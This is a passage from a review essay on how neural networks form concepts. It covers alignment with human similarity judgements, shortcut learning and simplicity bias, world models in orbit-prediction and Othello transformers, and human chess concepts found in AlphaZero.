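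| Fine: three things from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary: two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

On coarse triplets, the worst model was barely above chance before retraining, but afterwards every model agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did. This doesn't make the models more human than people, because a model can beat a typical person by always giving the most common answer. If 60 per cent of people give that answer on each triplet, a typical person agrees with the majority about 60 per cent of the time, while the model agrees every time.

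The retrained models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The models' representations also became more similar to one another, in this case because of shared human judgements.

Retraining also helped with practical tasks. When the models had to learn new categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and it rose 2.7-fold for one model and dataset. Performance improved on all four tests in which the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as other kinds of animal within the same broad category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics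 human thinking* (2025) says that the models "exhibit no loss in performance". That is too strong, because eight of the 40 single-picture comparisons showed no improvement.

These gains suggest that human groupings help a model learn categories that people care about. The gains are weaker evidence that human groupings are better for prediction in general, because people also chose the categories in the tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement with human judgements may not be desirable, because people make mistakes and their judgements may differ between individuals and cultures.

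### Can human-like groupings emerge without human judgements?

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, propose that people represent things as they do because they constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. A painter may care about an apple's colour, while someone hungry cares that it is food. To test the idea, they trained a network on thousands of small tasks, each with its own hidden rule, such as whether a picture shows a small animal. The network saw a sequence of pictures, was given the correct answer after each one, and had to work out the rule as it went along.

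This network received pictures as activations from an existing vision model, passed through a linear transformation that training also adjusted. Demircan and colleagues found that the transformed activations predicted the THINGS judgements better than the originals for all four vision models they tried, and did better on Levels in all but one of twelve comparisons. In an experiment where people had to learn a hidden category rule, the transformation improved predictions of their choices for all four models, but in a similar experiment with rewards it helped only two.

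Learning the same tasks without having to work out each rule from examples usually helped less. Using rules about textures and parts of objects instead of high-level concepts also usually helped less. This supports the idea that learning to learn matters, provided the tasks are of the right kind.

The training used no human similarity judgements, but human concepts could still have entered through the choice of tasks. The task rules came from a sparse autoencoder that the researchers had trained on CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote. A stricter test would derive the tasks from a model that had never learned from text or human categories.

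### Language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) finds that language models, which learn from text that people wrote, form broad categories like people's but are worse at finer distinctions, such as recognising that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It describes categorisation as a trade-off between compressing information and preserving its meaning. For example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which is shorter but keeps what matters for deciding what to do. Two systems could therefore share broad categories but discard different details.

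Muttenthaler and colleagues expected language models to share the weakness they had found in vision models. Next-word prediction mostly rewards a model for telling likely words apart, and much less for relating them to unlikely ones, so they thought it might lead models to neglect broad relations. The findings on broad categories are some evidence against this, but the two studies measured different things. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two Gemini models, which handle both text and images, on Levels. These models did about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the ones retrained with AligNet, so learning from a great deal of human text had not been enough to make them group pictures as people do.

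## Which feature does a model learn when several predict the answer?

Suppose all the food in a set of training pictures is green, and nothing else is. Then *green* and *food* predict the same answers, so a model's accuracy on such pictures doesn't show which it uses.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not under new conditions, and shortcut learning is models' tendency to rely on such features. In a well-known case, networks learned to recognise cows by the grass in the background. Shortcuts can be familiar concepts like grass, even though people don't use grass to decide what a cow is.

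### Predictivity and availability

One might expect a model to learn whichever feature is most reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that reliability, which they call predictivity, is only part of the explanation. If the label y is 1 or −1 and z is the value of a feature, the feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

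ρ = P(y = sign(z)).

The other part is availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. Grass that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small cow in the distance.

To vary reliability and availability separately, the researchers generated artificial data from two features. The core feature was right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut was right no more often than that. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input by a constant. The trained networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and when the constant was large enough, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less reliable than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut.

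Part of the cause is the function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, and with some approximations, Hermann and colleagues prove that amplification makes no difference if the neurons are linear. If the neurons replace negative sums with zero (ReLUs), the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ is how far the feature's average for each label lies from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.2 times the other's.

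The same thing happened with pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a standard image network favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing patches or colour from the background made them better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

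### Networks that ignored half of each picture

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can be extreme. The researchers joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so that either half gave the answer. Networks of four designs reached 100 per cent accuracy. Replacing the photograph with a random one didn't change their answers, but replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. In a similar experiment in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a network's answers matched the digit about 99 per cent of the time.

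The digits may have been better evidence, since a network trained on the photographs alone reached only 95.4 per cent accuracy. Shah and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this objection. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two classes needs. One feature needed a single piece but was right only 95 per cent of the time, while many others each needed six pieces and were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95 per cent accuracy, although they reached 100 per cent when that feature was removed from the data.

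Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a small network use the photographs. One can split each layer's weights into parts that read the input along different directions, and rank these parts by strength. Earlier experiments in the same work had shown that the strongest parts grow fastest in training and do most of the work. Yunis therefore proceeded in rounds:

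1. Train a network until it stops improving, and record the three strongest input directions in every layer.
2. Start again with a new network, and remove from every weight update anything that lies along the recorded directions.
3. Add the new network's strongest directions to the list and repeat.

In the first round, swapping a car for a truck had no effect on the network's answers. In later rounds the swap caused errors more than 60 per cent of the time, so the network was using the photograph more often than the digit. The strongest directions detected whole digits at first, then finer and finer curves in later rounds. The network began using the photographs only after Yunis had blocked most of what it could use in the digits, and its accuracy on new pictures fell.

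So the photographs were learnable, but in larger image networks, this method of recovering them gave no clear improvement over combining several independently trained networks. Yunis suspects that the larger networks learned the same features again along different directions.

### When is a complicated feature worth learning?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features as a matter of cost. Suppose someone has a set of pictures and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We can first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then whatever is needed to correct its errors. For N examples, the expected total is

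cost = L + N × (average of −log₂ p),

where L is the length of the rule in bits and p is the probability the rule gives to the correct label. The theory is that a network learns the rule with the lowest total cost.

A shortcut might take 10 bits to describe and be right 90 per cent of the time. Correcting its errors then takes −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits per example. A more complicated feature might take 1,000 bits to describe but always be right, so it needs no corrections. Without any rule, each label takes one bit.

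| Examples | No rule | Shortcut | Complicated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 57 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 713 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |

The complicated feature takes fewer bits in total than the shortcut when 0.47N exceeds the 990 extra bits needed to describe it, which happens after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut were right 95 per cent of the time, this would take about 3,500 examples. If it were always right, no amount of data would be enough, which fits the networks that never used the photographs.

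The row for 1,500 examples may also explain the more surprising result in Shah and colleagues' artificial data. With that many examples, the complicated feature is worth learning only if there is no shortcut. A network can therefore use an imperfect feature even when it has enough data to learn a perfect one.

The theory predicts that a model trained on little data will learn a simple feature, because the length of the rule matters more than its errors. As the dataset grows, the errors matter more, and the model eventually learns the most predictive feature, however complicated it is. More data therefore helps a model abandon a simple shortcut, but it can also lead the model to a complicated feature that is useful only in the places where the data came from.

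Marty and colleagues tested both predictions with networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In the first test, the digit's colour was a simple clue but less reliable than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second test, each picture had a small watermark that identified its source. The watermarks improved predictions, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Adding patterns to memorise delayed the switch.

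Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though real networks switched gradually rather than all at once. However, the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network of the same kind learned it, so the theory explains how networks trade ease of learning against reliability, but not why some features are easier to learn. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that researchers are still piecing together a mechanistic explanation of simplicity bias.

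### Changing what counts as simple

Some of these preferences come from design choices. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced the ReLU with a function that could take almost any shape and that they learned from data. They trained a new network with the function, measured the network's accuracy on pictures in which only the chosen half predicted the label, and adjusted the function to improve that accuracy.

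On a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph task, ordinary ReLU networks did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. When the researchers changed only the activation function, one learned function made the networks rely more on the photographs, and another made them rely more on the digits. Even with the first function, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of networks trained without the competing digits, and with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on digits. The researchers also had to know in advance which feature they wanted the networks to use.

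For ordinary image classification, the same search produced functions very similar to those already in use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had found these by trial and error, largely while trying to do well on image tasks. If so, the simplicity bias of modern networks partly reflects the problems researchers worked on.

The overall architecture also affects which feature a model learns. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each feature was a parity, which is whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of bits is odd or even. The network has to work this out without being told which positions count. If the first and third positions count, the answer for 1011 is "even". Longer strings make the feature less available, and wrong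 labels make it less predictive.

Transformers were more robust to wrong labels, but multilayer perceptrons handled long strings better. A perceptron reliably learned a 22-bit parity from about 80,000 examples, while a transformer reached only 70 per cent accuracy with 240,000. When two parities of different length and reliability both predicted the label, the architectures differed only slightly, and with at least 80,000 examples both used the better feature, which is consistent with the compression theory.

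A harder test combined five short parities, each right 60 per cent of the time, with one longer parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures usually failed to use the reliable parity if it had 10 or more bits. Unlimited new examples helped the perceptrons but often made the transformers worse. Transformers trained more slowly on varied data, so they could run out of training time before they learned the reliable parity. The compression theory accounts only for the amount of data, not for training time.

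The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It still shows that a feature can be easy for one kind of network and hard for another.

### Texture or shape?

The best-known claim about which features networks prefer comes from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled with the texture of clocks, and asked people and networks what they saw. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, mostly named the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

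shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

A model that gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers has a shape bias of 25 per cent. The score leaves out answers that match neither, so a model that recognised almost nothing could still have a high shape bias.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the experiment on several grounds. The added textures contained recognisable outlines and colours, so they were not pure textures. They covered the background as well as the object, which made them more available. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

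Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove local shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them. To remove texture, they smoothed the picture while keeping its edges. ResNet50, a conventionally trained network, kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture.

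That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the two edits were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the experiment left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison with people is more informative, because people and networks saw the same edited pictures. Twenty people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy after the shuffling. A ResNet50 trained with modern methods kept 62 per cent, so much of the original gap between networks and people came from how the network was trained rather than from its architecture.

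### Simple for a network, simple for a person

Many shortcuts are also simple for people. Grass, colour and background are everyday concepts that someone in a hurry might use too. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the squares was the most damaging edit for both people and ResNet50. But known shortcuts are a biased sample, because researchers can plant only features they have thought of and are more likely to notice features they can name.

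Other results suggest that the two kinds of simplicity differ. Most people can tell a car from a truck about as easily as a 0 from a 1, yet the networks used only the digits. We can describe a 22-bit parity to someone who knows what odd and even mean by saying which 11 positions count. This takes only 20 bits, since there are about 700,000 possibilities, yet the transformer still had trouble with the parity after 240,000 examples. People would probably also find it very hard to discover the positions from examples, so this result mainly shows that a rule can be short to state and still hard to learn.

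Marty and colleagues note that the length of a rule depends on what the learner already knows. People who see the photographs of cars and trucks have known both concepts for years, whereas the networks had to learn them from scratch. Earlier training can reduce this difference by making complicated features easier to learn. If that training uses material made by people, it may do the same for human concepts. Consistent with this, Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on pictures with text most closely matched people's pattern of reliance on different features. However, their result doesn't separate the effect of the text from other differences in training.

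Which feature is easier to learn also depends on the form of the input. The odd variable *match*, which is 1 for cheerful sport and gloomy politics, is a parity of an article's topic and tone. In ordinary text, words such as "goalkeeper" and "delightful" indicate topic and tone separately, but a network must combine the two to compute *match*, so it should find tone easier to learn. If the input were topic and *match* instead, tone would be the parity, and *match* should be easier to learn.

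## Does accurate prediction require learning the mechanism behind the data?

Planetary orbits are a good test case, because people have two accurate ways of predicting them and only one involves the mechanism. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet and the sun together,

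F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Either method gives next month's position of Mars, but Newton's force also explains tides and falling apples, and the ellipse does not. A network that predicts orbits well might rely on force, on ellipses, or on something that no physicist has a name for.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a mechanism without looking inside the model. They train the model on a small new task, then use its predictions on unseen cases to infer which inputs it treats as equivalent.

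One of their examples is a walk along a row of five squares. The input is the list of moves so far, and the true state is the square the walker has reached. Starting from square 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The test has four steps:

1. Give every square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model (train it further) to predict the labels for 100 lists of moves.
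3. Record its predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat with new labels and a new copy, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the predictions. The first measures whether the model respects the true states, and the second whether it distinguishes them:

R-IB = E[ 1(m(X), m(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(X), m(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here m(X) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input X, and φ(X) is the true state. The function 1(·, ·) is 1 if the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and over all the copies. Suppose four copies make these predictions:

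| Copy | "Right" (square 2) | "Right, right, left" (square 2) | "Right, right" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lists that end on square 2 get the same prediction from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. When each of them is compared with the list that ends on square 3, the predictions differ in three of eight cases, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two different squares get the same random label half the time. A model that always answered 0 would score 1 and 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

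After training on legal walks, every kind of network tested predicted a legal next move 100 per cent of the time. But on the rescaled scores, a transformer reached only 0.48 for respecting the squares and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each move, reached 0.78 and 0.92. Networks that predict equally well can therefore generalise quite differently, depending partly on their architecture.

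The probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter how the model stores that state. But the researcher has to propose the states in advance. A low score is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the proposed states, but it doesn't show what the model relies on instead.

### Good orbits, bad forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planet had not moved.

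Masses, positions and velocities vary continuously, so two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state. The researchers therefore compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. If the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, it would make similar predictions wherever the oracle did. Instead, its predictions often differed between similar states, and it often made similar predictions for very different ones.

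They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

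Missing information about the planet's mass probably doesn't explain the failure. A planet's path around a much heavier star barely depends on the planet's own mass, so it may be impossible for any predictor to work out that mass from the orbit. But in the first force experiment, the researchers rescaled the forces in each sequence, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant. In the second, the training data included two forces from every test orbit. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

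The strange formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that they follow some unfamiliar law instead, because symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find even when the predictions follow no formula.

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may destroy what it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning greatly changed the deeper layers. The fine-tuned model lost information about speed and radius, which change along an orbit, and relied on mass, which stays constant. A linear probe on the frozen original model recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation,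 the fine-tuned model predicted a quantity accurately even though the original model had failed to learn the dynamics.

So the transformer seems to have encoded something close to Newton's force after all. Being able to read the force off the transformer doesn't establish that the transformer used it to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues' result still shows that the transformer did not use it when learning a closely related task, although a physicist who knew the force law would have.

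### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on missing inductive biases, and add three.

The first is spatial smoothness. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors in the published orbit model and found that the direction that best tracked the true coordinate reached an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, with the quarters of the circle in roughly the right places but little order within each.

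To find out when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which need only one coordinate. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the error 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo this. Longer vectors helped only up to about eight entries.

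The law holds only for small experiments. For the original orbit model's 7,000 bins and 20 billion training tokens, it predicts an almost perfect map, but the actual R² was 0.86. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slows at large D. It's also unclear how much the poor map explains. The original transformer predicted positions extremely well, so its later layers presumably made up for much of what the token vectors lacked, although Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't compute gravity without reliable distances.

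The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. But small errors then grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off, because the network predicts a long path by feeding each prediction back in as input. The second bias, stability, comes from adding random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates work better than bins at every amount of data tested.

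This model learned ellipses. Linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, and a vector giving its orientation and how stretched it is, with an R² of about 0.998. Forces emerged clearly only with the third bias, temporal locality, which limits how many past positions the transformer can use.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
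| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer windows gave steadily better readings of the ellipse and worse readings of the force.

### Why the window decides

Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, a, and for short time steps Δt the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. Suppose a planet circles the star at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.98, −0.20) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20), but its true next position is (0.98, 0.20). The difference in the first coordinate, −0.04, is the acceleration times Δt². A network given only two positions can get the straight-line part by subtraction, but it must also compute something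 proportional to the force.

With 100 positions, the network can instead fit one curve to the whole path and continue it. Errors in individual positions then largely average out, whereas if the network sees only two positions, an error in either one directly affects the next prediction. This is why the long-window model predicted better, especially many steps ahead. Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that represents ellipses.

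Neither window completely rules out the other concept. Two positions are enough to determine the whole ellipse if the star's pull is known, and the latest position is enough to determine the force. That may be why even the weaker readings reached 0.9. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which test only whether the models encode these quantities, not whether they use them. The equation gives some reason to think the short-window model uses force, but a more direct test would be to change the force encoded in the model and check whether the planet's predicted path changes.

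### A board inside a list of moves

Experiments with the board game Othello seem to support a more optimistic answer. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as C5 followed by C6, with no board or rules.

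The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Probes with one hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to change which disc the probe detected, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

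Linear probes had seemed to fail on this network until researchers tested for *mine* and *yours* instead of *black* and *white*. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) also showed that the network uses the directions these probes found. Adding the right direction to the activations flips a disc in the network's representation of the board. After this edit, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors about which moves were legal on the new board, compared with 2.72 without it. *Mine* and *yours* suit the task because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Human players also use these concepts, although the researchers had first looked for different ones.

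Later work suggests that other networks learn the board too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* supports the finding with seven families of language models. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single transformers on two versions of the game at once. In one experiment, the second version had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards had a similarity of 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had therefore learned a structure that did not depend on the names.

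Chawla and colleagues call such a structure a world model, meaning an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Other researchers use the term for a model that predicts how the state will change. Othello-GPT's representation of the board clearly meets the first definition, but that isn't enough to determine how the network will generalise.

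### The board or the legal moves?

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. A transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer that started the probe's new tasks with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board when it generalised.

They suspected that the network groups boards by their legal next moves, since different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, some reconstructions had wrong discs but still allowed exactly the right moves.

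One would expect this if training rewards only the distinctions that affect the next prediction. But the interventions show that Othello-GPT does use individual squares, and prior training on games helped a good deal with other new tasks. For example, this training raised a transformer's accuracy at judging whether black or white had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how both findings can be true. They traced how training improved the network's representation of each square, and separated three sources of improvement:

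- *The next move.* A square that affects which moves are legal now is directly useful.
- *Later moves.* A transformer can look back at activations from earlier in the game, so storing a square now may help with a later prediction.
- *Shared weights.* The same weights process every point in the game, so a computation that is useful at one point also runs at others.

The first source had no detectable effect on squares that didn't affect the next move, but the other two still improved how the network represented them. Linear probes could read these squares too, though less accurately than the squares that did affect the next move. So the network represents the whole board, with a bias towards the parts that determine the legal moves.

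The network also seems to have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty, though editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions.

The training games matter as well. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports earlier work in which a network trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, did not treat identical boards as the same state. It could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Experts follow a limited range of openings, so training on their games does less to make a network ignore how a position came about.

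### General biases or a hint from physics?

One reading of this evidence is that training a model to predict doesn't favour human concepts, because it rewards any distinctions that improve predictions. Results from other tasks support this reading. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies agents that learn an internal model of simple physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards although their internal models predicted badly even a few steps ahead. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent that had learned about rewards and actions, and made it plan with its internal model alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of three image-based tasks, because those parts had been compensating for a poor model of the mechanism.

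The other reading is that learning to predict does lead a model to human concepts if it has a few general biases. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that his team asked only whether models have gone from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they can, at least for simple orbits. The first two biases are general enough, since nearby positions are similar and measurements contain errors in almost any physical system. But those two biases led to ellipses, which are a human concept but not the mechanism behind the orbits.

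The two-position window is harder to defend as a general bias. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that, under Newton's law, the next position can be predicted from only the current and previous ones. It also works only because all their simulated stars had the same pull. In the original orbit data the stars differed in mass, so a network would need at least three positions to infer the strength of a star's pull. The comparison may also have favoured ellipses in the long-window model, because every simulated orbit began at the planet's closest point to the star. Any network whose input included the first position could infer the ellipse's orientation from it.

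Still, the window provides only part of the answer. It would work just as well for a weight on a spring as for a planet, so the network had to learn from the data how the force depends on distance. Lemos and colleagues (2023), whose work Vafa and colleagues cite as a success, gave their network a much bigger hint. They built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture, and it then recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

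So the second reading seems right about ellipses but only partly right about force, because the researchers had to know roughly what kind of law to expect. A fairer test would choose the window without that knowledge, for example by training on many physical systems and taking the shortest window that predicts all of them well. It would also include paths that are not ellipses, such as those of a spacecraft firing its engine or a planet with two suns. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to predict unfamiliar situations better. If it does, training for accuracy on varied data might favour force without a hint from the researchers.

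## What concepts do models form without human examples?

Language and image models may contain human concepts only because people made their training data. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a cleaner test because it learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules. It became stronger than the best human players without training on human games. If its network contains the concepts in chess books, it can't have copied them from people.

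Chess is an imperfect test, because people invented it. Its rules define *check*, for example, so any competent player needs that concept. But king safety and the value of a queen in pawns aren't in the rules, so finding those concepts in the network is more informative.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to explore continuations. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search favours and the games' actual results. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network alone.

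The researchers defined a concept as a function that gives each position a number. *Bishop pair*, for instance, is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own, mostly about specific patterns such as forks and pins.

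For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, at all 20 layers and many stages of training, to find where and when the concept became readable. Many concepts were barely readable until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy then rose quickly, mostly over the first ten layers. By step 64,000, probes on the tenth layer explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall position score. Probes did much worse on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier to read.

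The probes could never read some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. Many of these concepts involved pawns. The researchers suspect their method caused this, because it penalised probes for using many neurons and information about pawns may be spread over more of them. Other concepts, including threats and the balance of material (the pieces each side has left), were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in the later ones, which may have discarded them or stored them in a nonlinear form.

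In the 2022 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict the network's forecast of the result. When they used only the difference in piece counts, each piece's weight settled near the value that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material had a detectable weight after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games from different stages of training and found a similar order.

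This suggests that the network uses these concepts, but the evidence is correlational. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and that no particular score proves a concept is present. Interventions are also difficult because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

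In some positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White. In each of the 12 most extreme cases, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently has to look ahead a little. The network's concept of a good position was therefore close to Stockfish's but not the same.

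A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, but runs differed in their choice of openings. In one well-known position, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 93 per cent and another gave it 6 per cent. Human experts consider that reply and its main rival about equally good.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They started from the program's choices instead of a list of concepts, collecting positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with some that it rejected.

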